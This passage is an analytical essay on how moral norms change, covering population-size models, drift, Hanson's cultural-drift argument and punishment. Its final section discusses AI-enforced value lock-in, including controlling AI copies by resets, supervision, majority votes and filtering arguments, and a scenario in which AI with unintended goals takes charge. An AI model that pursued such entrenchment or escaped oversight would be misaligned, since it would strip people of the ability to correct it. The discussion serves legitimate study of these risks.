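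One way to calculate the effective number of sources, taken from population genetics, is to divide one by the chance that two randomly chosen learners learned from the same source. With 1,000 equally popular sources, that chance is one in 1,000, so the effective number is 1,000. If instead one source supplies 90 per cent of all learning and 1,000 others share the rest, the chance is about 81 per cent, and the effective number is about 1.2 whether there are a million learners or a billion.

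This number sets the speed of neutral drift. If people copy exactly and nobody has a new idea, the chance that two people hold different views falls by 0.1 per cent in a generation with 1,000 equal sources, and by 81 per cent with the dominant source. A source may contain many views, as a library does, and we would then have to count its authors instead of treating it as one source.

Improvement can continue even when there is a single source. Everyone in Henrich's model copies the same person, and all the new variation comes from learners' different errors and experiments. Improvement depends on learners erring independently and on others being able to notice and copy a better result. By his formula, a billion independent learners could sustain a skill with *a*/*b* of up to about 21. If the same billion fell into 100 blocs, and everyone within a bloc made the same mistakes, they would count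 as only 100 learners. The limit would then be about 5, well below the limit for 800 Tasmanians.

### What carries over to morals

Henrich's learners can see who makes the best fishhooks, but people disagree about who has the best values. To apply the formula to values, we have to choose a standard, such as how reliably people keep promises to strangers. If people choose whom to copy for reasons unrelated to promises, the person they copy will on average keep promises no more reliably than anyone else. The term *b* ln *N* then disappears, and average reliability changes by −*a* + 0.577*b* regardless of population size.

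People might instead use success as a rough guide. Henrich allows for this with skills, because someone who copies a successful hunter will pick up some of whatever made the hunter successful. But if the person everyone copies is only half as far above the average as the best person, the population needed when *a*/*b* is 7 rises from 616 to about 379,000, which is 616 squared. Success can also be a harmful moral guide. In eighteenth-century Liverpool, for example, a young merchant who copied the most successful merchants would have learned to trade in slaves.

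Henrich and colleagues, defending his model, report an experiment in which people copied successful individuals more when some options paid better than others, and copied the majority more when all that mattered was matching everyone else's choice. Many norms are closer to the second case. A rule about queuing, for example, works only if others follow it. Vaesen and colleagues, who criticize the model, cite simulations in which copying the majority removes the effect of population size. So there is less reason to expect large populations to develop better norms than better tools.

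Larger populations may still keep more variety. In another model that Henrich and colleagues describe, they retain more separate traits even when people copy at random, because fewer traits disappear by chance. Language offers some empirical evidence, since speakers, like people who share norms, need to agree with one another. Polynesian languages with more speakers gained new words faster, and those with fewer speakers lost words faster. A large society might similarly keep more minority moral views, although rival norms can't coexist as easily as words can, and the process doesn't favour good views over bad ones.

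Henrich's model fits moral institutions better than moral ideas. Running a court or a fair election takes skill, and outsiders can often see which ones work. A small isolated country could plausibly lose the skill to run them, even if its citizens still believed in fairness.

It is harder to judge whether partial separation helps. *Collective minds* suggests that full connection may help people's beliefs converge, while partial connection helps people accumulate inventions. Convergence may be what people want for an established norm, but some separation could give supporters of a new norm time to work out what it requires before the majority talks them out of it. The Quakers, for example, enforced their norm against slave trading among themselves before they campaigned for it with outsiders.

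But the students in Derex and Boyd's experiment saw a score for every remedy, so everyone could see when a visitor's recipe was better. A visiting Quaker and a slaveholder have no such score to show which of them is right, and their meeting may produce a quarrel instead of a new idea. Separation can also protect bad norms from criticism. A community that forces girls to marry at twelve may keep doing so because its members rarely hear from anyone who objects.

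## When inherited values fit and when they drift into harm

The survival of a custom, which people often cite in its defense, shows at best that the custom suited the conditions in which it lasted. This is some evidence in its favor, because a rule that ruined everyone who followed it would probably have died out. Whether people should keep copying the custom depends on how much those conditions have changed and on whether anyone would notice if it stopped working.

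### When copying pays

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) showed that copying can spread through a population without making its members better off on average. He imagined a species, the "snerdwump", with two kinds of learner. Individual learners work out which behaviour suits the current environment, which takes effort and risk. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes little effort, but the behaviour they copy may be out of date.

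*Model 18*, from the same tutorial series as Mesoudi's version of Henrich's model, gives a numerical example of this. Everyone has a basic fitness, or expected reproductive success, of 1, and correct behaviour adds 1. Individual learning lowers fitness by 0.2 and has a 50 per cent chance of producing the correct behaviour, so individual learners have an average fitness of 1.3. Copying does not lower fitness, but in each generation there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment changes and makes all previously learned behaviour incorrect.

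The first copier in a population of individual learners does well, with an average fitness of 1.45, so copiers multiply. They then increasingly copy one another, and fewer people check the environment. Copiers stop spreading at 83 per cent of the population, when their average fitness has fallen to 1.3, the same as everyone's before anybody copied. Only a third of the population now behaves correctly, compared with half at the start, but the effort that copiers save makes up the difference. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies*, found that when individuals interact only with those nearby, copying can spread even while it lowers average fitness.

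Copied behaviour can fit the environment well only if the environment changes very slowly. Rogers calculated that if 90 per cent of learners copy, a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment requires an average of 162 generations between environmental changes, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless, and he noted that his model did not let people copy those who do well, prefer useful behaviours, improve what they copy, or choose when to copy. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed that people copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. In the example above, if everyone learned this way, about 91 per cent would behave correctly and average fitness would rise to about 1.87. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always does better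 than pure copying. Other strategies can displace it only if copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

Critical copying depends on people noticing when a copied behaviour is wrong. If they noticed only one error in ten, about 34 per cent would behave correctly and average fitness would be 1.33, hardly better than in Rogers's population. Since bad norms are harder to spot than bad tools, critical copying probably helps less with values. Rogers also warned that his model is a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes that the benefit of a behaviour doesn't depend on what others are doing. The model therefore fits poorly with values such as keeping promises, whose benefit depends on how others behave.

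### Unstable climates and sudden shifts

If tradition is most useful in a stable environment, people whose ancestors lived in one should value it more. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested this with climate records in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they measured how much temperatures varied across 20-year generations between the years 500 and 1900. They then compared this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in almost 100 countries how important tradition is to them, and with census and ethnographic data on whether particular practices had persisted.

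People whose ancestors lived through more climatic instability think it less important to maintain traditions and customs, and they have kept fewer of them. This difference in attitudes appears both across countries and between ethnic groups within the same country, so national laws and schools probably don't fully explain it.

The finding is less secure than it first appeared. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's description of its individual-level analyses with the code behind them and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction fixed some, but the rest affected a substantial portion of the observations. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, they found "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition. The hypothesis is still reasonable, but this is modest evidence for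 it. It also concerns how much people value their traditions, not whether those traditions are good.

Long calm periods can also leave a population unable to adapt to a large change. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, simulated environments in which most of the variation comes from large but rare shifts. During the calm stretches, individuals who experiment are at a disadvantage because they gain little from it, so natural selection may remove them. If only conformists are left when a large shift comes, nobody discovers what works in the new conditions, and the population may die out.

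In the simulations, conformists were less likely to take over completely when individual learning took little effort, when the population was large, or when learners copied their parents instead of the majority. Once everyone copied, the population usually died out unless people preferred to copy successful individuals. *Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) mentions the Maya of southern Mexico and the Norse settlers of Greenland as possible cases. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, because deforestation, over-hunting or overpopulation could also have caused such collapses. Still, the simulations show why a century of calm would be poor evidence that a society could safely stop experimenting, since experimenters look like a waste of effort until conditions change.

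### What chance can do

Values can also change while conditions stay the same, through neutral drift. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one of two views about a custom, and in every generation each person copies a randomly chosen member of the previous one. Some people are never copied, so the surviving views trace back to fewer and fewer members of the first generation, and eventually to one. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be that one, so a view held by 300 of them has a 30 per cent chance of becoming universal. In general, a neutral variant held by a share *p* of the population becomes universal with probability *p*. For a new view with a single supporter, the chance is one in 1,000.

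If people copy a view slightly more often than its rival, its chances improve. Call the advantage *s*, so that an *s* of 0.01 means people copy the view 1 per cent more often. A standard formula from population genetics gives the approximate chance that a view with one supporter among *N* people becomes universal:

(1 − exp(−2*s*)) / (1 − exp(−2*Ns*)).

Among 1,000 people, a view with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, twenty times the neutral figure, while one with a 1 per cent disadvantage has practically no chance. If the difference is only 0.01 per cent, the favoured view has a 0.11 per cent chance and the disfavoured one 0.09 per cent, so luck decides nearly everything. Luck outweighs selection when the advantage or disadvantage is much smaller than about 1/*N*, which is 0.1 per cent here.

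*N* in this formula is the effective population size, so a large country whose people learn from very few sources could lose a slightly better norm by bad luck. But neutral drift is too slow to explain most of the moral change that people notice, such as the shift in American opinion on homosexuality within a lifetime. When a new neutral view becomes universal, it takes about 2*N* generations on average, or some 50,000 years for 1,000 people.

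### Hanson's argument

Hanson's worry about maladaptive drift concerns a different process, cultural group selection, in which cultures whose norms help them grow, survive or attract imitators gradually replace the others. *My Culture Posts* lists dozens of pieces in which he develops the argument, including *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). *Our Big Oops* (2025) is a short version.

A person or firm can try a new technique alone, so Hanson expects techniques to keep improving. But some norms bind everyone in a culture, and he thinks these improve mainly when cultures with bad norms fail and their neighbours replace them. This works only if there are many different cultures, those that go wrong suffer for it, and neither the norms nor the surrounding conditions change too fast. Hanson argues that all these conditions held in 1700 and none hold now, so shared norms have probably moved away from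 what sustains a society.

### Can some norms improve only through competition between cultures?

In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, Hanson compares shared norms to a company's rules about paperwork. An employee can't simply ignore the rules, so they improve mostly when companies with better rules win business from the rest. He says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, and that more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rainforests, than from species in large, uniform ones. He infers from this that competition between groups matters more than improvement within them.

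The analogy has limits, because people often learn across cultural boundaries, whereas members of different species generally can't interbreed. The interviewer pointed out that a company's finance department may learn more from other companies' finance departments than from engineers in the same company. Hanson accepts that the boundaries differ from one behaviour to another. He worries mainly about legal, moral and regulatory rules that people want everyone to follow, sometimes worldwide.

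British abolition shows that even these rules can change from within, without another culture first replacing Britain's. Hanson allows for such changes but treats them as random with respect to a society's survival. So the disagreement is about whether internal campaigns tend to improve norms or only change them.

### Are cultures fewer and more alike?

Hanson estimates that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living around a village. Governments then turned them, often by force, into a few hundred nations with common languages, religions and markets. He argues that the world's elites have merged into a single culture over the last century.

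The formula for chance shows why the number of cultures might matter. As a rough illustration, suppose that cultures copy one another and that a new norm makes a culture 1 per cent more likely to have its ways adopted elsewhere. Among 100,000 cultures, that norm has a 2 per cent chance of becoming universal, while a norm with a 1 per cent disadvantage has practically none. Among ten cultures, the chances are 11 per cent with the advantage and 9 per cent with the disadvantage, so competition would hardly distinguish between the two norms.

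But Hanson probably overstates how many independent cultures there used to be. Thousands of Catholic villages took their marriage rules from one church, so they might count as a single culture on that subject. He may also understate how many there are today. When the interviewer asked for an index of cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. He considers differences in food, clothing and holidays shallow, and looks instead at matters such as marriage and how many children people have. The interviewer replied that religious and conservative people still tend to have more children than others. Hanson answered that even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

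He is probably right about the direction, though nobody has measured the size of the fall. The surveys behind moral argument theory show opinion on many questions moving the same way in dozens of countries. This could be because of a shared elite culture, or because the same arguments persuade people in different places.

### Was selection between cultures ever strong enough?

Most peasants in 1700 lived close to starvation, and Hanson thinks neighbours soon absorbed any village whose customs went badly wrong. Rich, healthy and peaceful societies rarely disappear. His most recent clear example of a society disappearing is the Austrian empire, which fell in the First World War.

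A calculation with invented rates shows how strong selection between cultures would have had to be to spread helpful norms in time. Suppose 10 per cent of cultures without a helpful norm collapse each generation, compared with 5 per cent of those with it, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. If 1 per cent of cultures have the norm at first, half will have it after about 85 generations, or more than 2,000 years. Hanson estimates that conditions before 1700 changed substantially over about a thousand years, so at these rates many helpful norms would have spread too late to help.

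If 30 per cent of the cultures without the norm collapsed in each generation, half of all cultures would have the norm after about 15 generations, or less than 400 years. So selection between cultures may have removed disastrous customs without refining the rest much.

Norms spread faster when people copy a thriving neighbour before their own culture collapses. Hanson thinks liberal attitudes spread in recent centuries because the most successful societies were liberal and the others feared being left behind. But if imitation was an important form of selection, peace and wealth have not ended it. Travel, statistics and news make it easier to see how other countries are doing, though not which of a successful country's norms made it successful. Imitators may therefore also copy practices that didn't contribute to that success, as when countries that adopted Britain's factories also took up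 football.

### Do argument and evidence select?

Hanson also argues that everything now changes faster. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, while the human population took about a thousand years to double before 1700. Norms also change more because people set out to change them. Hanson says that from about 1900, cultural elites began to admire deliberate change, and high schools and universities brought young people together to campaign for it. In surveys he has run, the young won at least three-quarters of the conflicts between young and old. He doesn't think these movements choose their causes by asking what will help a society last: "From the point of view of adaptation, it's kind of random."

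The evidence on how quickly values and norms change is mixed. Attitudes to homosexuality have changed quickly in many countries, but everyday manners have changed little overall.

Activists also don't win at random, since positions with better arguments about harm and fairness tend to gain support. Harm to a society's members is at least a rough guide to harm to the society. People also respond to results. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, largely on moral grounds. American society survived the norm's failure, and the country repealed the ban in 1933 after people saw its effects and support fell.

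Hanson's reply is the title of his September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. An argument can persuade everyone and still have consequences that nobody foresaw. Prohibition's harms were easy to notice because bootlegging and gang violence appeared within a few years. If a change in how people raise children weakened a society over a century, hardly anyone would connect the two. Argument and evidence do select among norms, but they probably work much better on quick, visible harms than on slow ones. Hanson's claim is therefore narrower than the one he started from, but still worrying.

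He also uses "drift" for both a random walk away from customs that used to work and a predictable return to human nature once selection no longer suppresses it. He suggests, for example, that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity and less war, work and religion. This return resembles cultural attraction. Merging cultures makes a random walk more dangerous because it leaves fewer alternatives to fall back on. But if all cultures are returning to the same human nature, having more of them would help only if some resisted.

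### What falling fertility shows

Hanson's main evidence for cultural drift is that people in rich societies have too few children to replace themselves. He developed the theory partly to explain falling fertility, after noticing that several cultural trends were reducing births and wondering why so many had gone in the same direction at once. Falling fertility therefore can't be an independent test of the theory. He mentions other possible symptoms, such as rising mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education and medicine, but these are less clear-cut, and each could have causes unrelated to cultural drift.

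Family size fell sharply in countries as different as Iran and Korea as they grew richer. If norms were drifting at random, it should have risen in some countries and fallen in others, so the decline looks more like a common response to new conditions, such as contraception, longer schooling and lower child mortality.

Hanson could accept this and still be worried. A predictable response can still fail to sustain a population if it comes from preferences that developed under very different conditions. Norms clearly matter too. The Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, live in rich countries and have been doubling about every 20 years. But both groups keep apart from much of the society around them, so their growth doesn't show how fertility would change if everyone else changed only their values. The evidence supports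 the view that the norms and conditions of rich societies together produce too few births, but it gives much less support to the view that random drift is the reason.

Hanson projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, that innovation will then stop, and that groups like the Amish will dominate within a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish today. If they kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. If they doubled every 30 years instead, there would be only about 410 million after 300 years. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggested that a growing Amish population might also split, with some members rediscovering liberal values.

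The prediction about innovation is also uncertain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview and broadly sympathetic to Hanson, calls it the weakest part of his argument. It quotes Boyd and Richerson, who think that universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Boyd would be more worried if there were 100,000 people left. Henrich's formula implies that halving a population of ten billion would make the hardest skill it could sustain only about 3 per cent less difficult. Hanson replies that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics, in which the rate of innovation falls with population. But Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on most, says his own results "are not a forecast".

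### What "maladaptive" means for a value

In biology, a trait is maladaptive if it lowers reproductive success. A good value can be maladaptive, since a norm of caring for strangers could hold a culture back, and Buchanan and Powell's surplus moral constraints show that an adaptive value need not be good. If selection between cultures were as strong as Hanson thinks it was in 1700, it would favour whatever helped cultures survive war and famine, including some of those constraints.

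Hanson argues that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to exist, because "maladaptive lineages go away". He doesn't claim that adaptive values are morally better. His argument is correct, but values also pass between people who aren't related. For example, few of the Britons who came to oppose the slave trade were descended from Quakers. A value whose supporters have few children can survive as long as other people keep having children and some of those children can be persuaded to adopt it.

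*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced liberal societies, cultural selection would be working normally. The losses Hanson warns of, such as liberality and innovation, matter only to people who already value those things. Hanson agreed, and replied that Romans who liked their own culture should have wanted to prevent Christian culture from replacing it. He thinks people need to look at their culture from outside to see that it is in danger, even if their reasons for saving it come from that culture.

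This answer makes the argument conditional. People who value open inquiry have a reason to care whether societies that practise it can last. But the argument gives them no reason to adopt whichever values would last longest, since giving up open inquiry to ensure their culture's survival would mean losing what they wanted to preserve.

### Whether freezing values would help

Someone who fears drift might want to freeze values, and a toy example shows when this would work. Suppose a norm, such as how much of their income people owe to their relatives, can be placed on a scale, and one point on that scale best sustains the society. The norm starts at that point. In some cases the best point stays put, and in others it moves one unit per generation as conditions change. Unless it is frozen, the norm also moves one unit per generation, up or down at random. The table shows the norm's typical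 distance (root mean square) from the best point after ten generations.

| What happens to the norm | Best point stays put | Best point moves |
|---|---|---|
| People freeze it | 0 | 10 |
| It drifts and nobody corrects it | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| It drifts, and people correct a fifth of the error each generation | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Freezing a norm works perfectly if the norm starts out right and the best norm never changes. If the best norm changes, freezing is hardly better than random drift, and even weak correction is much better than either. Freezing a norm that starts out wrong also preserves the error.

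A freeze would therefore address only the speed at which norms change, which is one part of Hanson's diagnosis. It wouldn't address changing conditions, and a worldwide freeze would also end the variety and selection that he thinks are already too weak. In the interview, he says that stopping all change is neither feasible nor particularly desirable, and he looks for remedies that would restore or replace variety and selection. Models of learning also suggest that variety becomes more useful as conditions become less stable. Kandler and Laland, in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists in variable environments*, found that greater cultural diversity led to better adaptation in more unstable environments.

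The case for keeping a norm fixed is strongest when changing conditions seem unlikely to make it wrong. A ban on torture is a good candidate, because new technology or greater wealth gives little reason to relax it. Norms about inheritance, schooling or the care of the old are worse ones, because they depend on how long people live, what work they do and how many children they have. Even for these norms, Hanson's argument is a reason to make large changes more slowly, or to try them in a few places first, so that people can see the effects before everyone adopts them.

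## Whether AI-enforced values would halt moral change

Anyone who wants to freeze a norm has to deal with people who want to depart from it. Societies have mostly relied on punishment, which works unevenly because many offenders escape it. Advanced AI might make enforcement nearly perfect, and some researchers think it could then hold a set of values in place for millions of years.

### How punishment keeps a norm in place

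Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can keep almost any behaviour common, whether or not it benefits the group. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people do best if they obey the norm and leave the punishing to others. Boyd and Richerson explain why people might punish anyway with a "moralistic" strategy, whose followers obey the norm and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Once nearly everyone follows this strategy, anyone who stops obeying or punishing is punished, and the strategy persists if the penalties are severe enough. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) adds that punishment is easier to sustain when the whole group shares the burden, as when people shun an offender.

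This argument does not depend on what the norm requires. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can stabilise. In a model from *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence compares two quantities. A person gains by departing from a norm only if

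*B* > *d* × *P*,

where *B* is the benefit of departing, *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty. Suppose that criticising the state religion is worth 20 to someone and the penalty is 100. If the authorities detect 10 per cent of critics, the expected penalty is 10 and the person gains by speaking. At 20 per cent the two sides balance, and at 99 per cent the expected penalty is almost five times the benefit.

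People differ in how much they want to speak. The table assumes that the benefit is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population.

| Chance of detection | Share who gain by departing, if the penalty is 100 | Penalty needed to deter someone with 20 to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 200 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 |
| 90% | 10% | 22 |
| 99% | 1% | 20 |

Better detection makes harsh penalties unnecessary, so a society with almost perfect enforcement might look quite mild. The last people it deters are those who care most about departing from the norm, and they are likely to include its most sincere critics. In this example, raising the penalty from 100 to 102 would deter the final 1 per cent too.

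*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would punish one another into doing harm. Players in groups of four could pay into a common pool. In one version, each unit paid in returned 0.2 units to each player, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. Players paid in an average of 0.7 units per round when they could not punish one another, and 3.4 when they could. The groups with punishment ended up poorer. In a second experiment, most people thought that others would consider it inappropriate to contribute nothing, although contributing nothing was best for everyone. Among 30 people who read records of earlier games with punishment, those who saw more punishment condemned non-contributors more strongly. Punishment may therefore affect people's sense of what is right as well as their behaviour, though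 30 people is a small sample.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that people punish those who fail to cooperate, not those who merely differ from the majority. An automated enforcer would make this distinction only if its designers built it in.

Competition between groups also limits bad norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer's marriage-payment customs helped them maintain larger tribes and field larger forces, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many of them. On this account, punishment keeps norms stable within each group, and competition determines which group's norms spread. Under a single worldwide enforcer, punishment would still stabilize norms,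 but there would be no competing groups whose norms could replace them.

### The technical case for lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed technical case that AI could enforce values almost indefinitely. They define global value lock-in as a change from a period when powerful actors might end up with many different values to one when they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition covers only the values of those with power. It also doesn't distinguish a dictator's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has debated for centuries and would still listen to a new argument, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

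The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution staffed by such systems would not depend on soldiers and officials who might change their minds.

Such an institution could store its values with almost no copying error. Suppose damage corrupts a given bit of data in 1 per cent of stored copies. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five, about 0.001 per cent. If the institution keeps the copies far apart and replaces damaged ones, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

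Storing a text perfectly would not settle how to apply it, as the courts' changing use of the Fourteenth Amendment shows. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined, but an institution could run its stored interpreter and ask it about any new case. This would preserve a value's wording, verdicts and reasons together, which no human tradition has done.

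An AI that governs has to keep learning, however, and learning might shift its values even if the hardware works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier version that it has tested thoroughly.
- It could have copies with less experience supervise copies with more, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
- For important decisions, it could brief many fresh copies in different ways and follow the majority, so that random shifts cancel out.
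- If some argument still changed the copies' values, it could build simple systems to recognise that argument and keep the others from meeting it.

At the extreme, the institution could forbid all reasoning that might shift its values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could even halt technological progress to prevent new dilemmas. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would also block changes that come from reflection and better information, and they hope many institutions would want such changes. They add that resetting minds in this way would seriously wrong humans and might also seriously wrong AI systems.

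All of this requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its builders intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. A dominant institution could rely on human-level systems, test them for as long as it liked, and ban rivals that were more capable but harder to control. If even the easier problem proved too hard, they think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge.

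### MacAskill's additions

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over the army and the police. The power periodically reloads the original AGI to check that later versions still agree with it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the American Constitution.

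Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers who preferred not to live forever could design successors who shared their values. They could also design citizens who approved of the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. This would reduce *B* to zero in the inequality above, so even a tiny chance of a tiny penalty would deter everyone.

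A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them would last about 1.3 million years. But a regime with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period has only about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17, and one with a 90 per cent chance has about a 17 per cent chance. The argument therefore holds only if the regime becomes more secure over time. Better technology might make it so, but there is no evidence from past regimes on anything like this timescale.

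Both works claim more firmly that lock-in is feasible than that it is likely. Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly arguing about feasibility, and suggest that few people might choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. MacAskill is "not confident" that the events he describes will occur, but he thinks it reasonably likely that something in our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future in this way. He points out that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and their ideologies, and that very rapid technological change would give them urgent reasons to do so.

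### What a majority vote filters out

Of the proposed safeguards, voting looks the least threatening to moral innovation, since the copies do at least hear new arguments. Suppose an institution puts a new moral argument to 101 fresh copies of its AI, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. About 30 copies will usually accept it, but the argument passes only if at least 51 do. The probability of this is

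Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.3*ᵏ* × 0.7¹⁰¹⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

which is about 0.000013, or one in 77,000. If a single copy had made the decision, the argument would have had a 30 per cent chance. If the institution repeated the vote every year with fresh copies, the argument would take about 77,000 years on average to pass. With 1,001 copies, the chance in any one vote would be less than one in 10³⁹.

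The vote is supposed to remove random errors, and if each copy had a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would practically never be wrong. But because the method only counts votes, it also removes any insight that most copies miss. If each copy had a 60 per cent chance of accepting an argument, the argument would pass about 98 per cent of the time. The vote therefore blocks a new argument only while most copies reject it, and the resets prevent it from gaining support.

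British opponents of the slave trade also began as a small minority, and an early vote would have defeated them. But they could keep talking to the people who outvoted them, and some of those people changed their minds. When an institution resets its copies after each vote, the 30 or so that accepted the argument have no chance to persuade the rest, so the next panel starts from the same 30 per cent.

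The result depends on the copies judging independently, which copies of one AI may not do. If they all respond identically, 101 copies are no better than one, and the argument passes 30 per cent of the time. Random errors would then get through just as easily, which is why Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies slightly different backgrounds. They also suggest letting copies discuss a decision, so that a minority with a good argument might persuade the others. An institution could also let a minority reopen a question without letting it decide the answer.

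### Which sources of moral change would dry up

People might keep having new moral ideas under such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues think that one with overwhelming military power could mostly ignore what its subjects believed, as long as it stopped them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. It would have reason to suppress ideas only if they might corrupt its AI systems or help spread a dangerous technology. If new ideas did stop, the more likely cause would be that AI systems had taken over most intellectual work and the institution forbade them to think about certain questions.

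People could still persuade one another under AI-enforced values. But if an AI enforced a constitution that permitted slavery, slavery would remain legal even if 95 per cent of citizens came to oppose it. In Britain, by contrast, mass petitions preceded the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. AI enforcement could stop institutions from changing while people's opinions changed freely, and the case that moral innovations accumulate is strongest for institutions.

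Citizens whose designers had fixed their values could not persuade one another to change them. Some people might also fix their own values. MacAskill expects technology that lets people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. He suggests that a religious zealot might choose unshakeable faith, or that communities might press their members to make their abhorrence of certain views permanent. In the openness models, people become closed by learning from others, but people with this technology could become closed in a single step.

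Immortality and designed successors would remove generational replacement, which accounts for much of the change in public opinion. How much generational replacement changes governments is less clear. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and an immortal dictator would still face those.

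A world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its citizens a better way of living. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously "richer and happier". Competition could also fade without a world government. MacAskill suggests that if defence became much easier than attack, several powers might each keep their territory forever, particularly if they settled different star systems. These powers might hold different values, but none could impose its values on another by conquest. They could still learn from one another unless their enforcers prevented it. Hanson would probably consider the loss of competition the most serious loss, since he thinks shared norms improve mainly through competition between cultures.

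New technology has changed values too. Finnveden and colleagues give the examples of farming, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear if society ever invented everything it could, or if an institution banned further invention.

Enforced stability would end cumulative moral change only under demanding conditions. An institution that merely protected its own power could stop moral change in law while it continued in private life. To end moral change everywhere, the institution would also have to control what people think, or create people who never want to think differently.

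### Slowing moral change and halting it

Incomplete enforcement would slow moral change instead of halting it. In the earlier example, where people adopt a view and give it up at constant rates, support rises from 20 to 51 per cent in twenty years and eventually approaches 75 per cent. If censorship cut both rates by 99 per cent, support would still approach 75 per cent, but would take about 2,000 years to reach 51 per cent. If both rates fell to zero, support would stay at 20 per cent.

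Over a million years, the slowed society ends up with the same values as the free one, and only the halted society does not. This is why people who care mainly about the very long term worry much more about permanent lock-in than about ordinary repression. But for the roughly 80 generations who live through those 2,000 years, the slowed society would be hardly better than the halted one.

Real censors also rarely slow change equally in both directions. Suppose they punish people who adopt the new view but not people who abandon it. If the adoption rate falls from 3 per cent a year to 0.03 per cent while the abandonment rate stays at 1 per cent, support declines from 20 per cent towards 3 per cent. Censorship then changes where opinion ends up as well as how fast it gets there, without halting change.

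### Locking in verdicts, prohibitions or procedures

The damage from a lock-in also depends on what people lock in. Finnveden and colleagues give examples of goals that an institution could preserve, including always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, banning certain weapons, and making future decisions democratically. The first goal settles every question that could arise. The weapons ban settles one question and leaves others open, while the commitment to democracy settles only how decisions are made.

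In the toy society with 20 settled moral questions, two come open each generation. If the society permanently locks in three prohibitions, such as bans on torture, slavery and weapons that could destroy civilisation, an average of 1.7 questions still come open each generation, compared with none if it locks in all 20 verdicts. A short list of prohibitions therefore leaves most moral change possible, but a mistaken prohibition would permanently block any improvement that depended on removing it.

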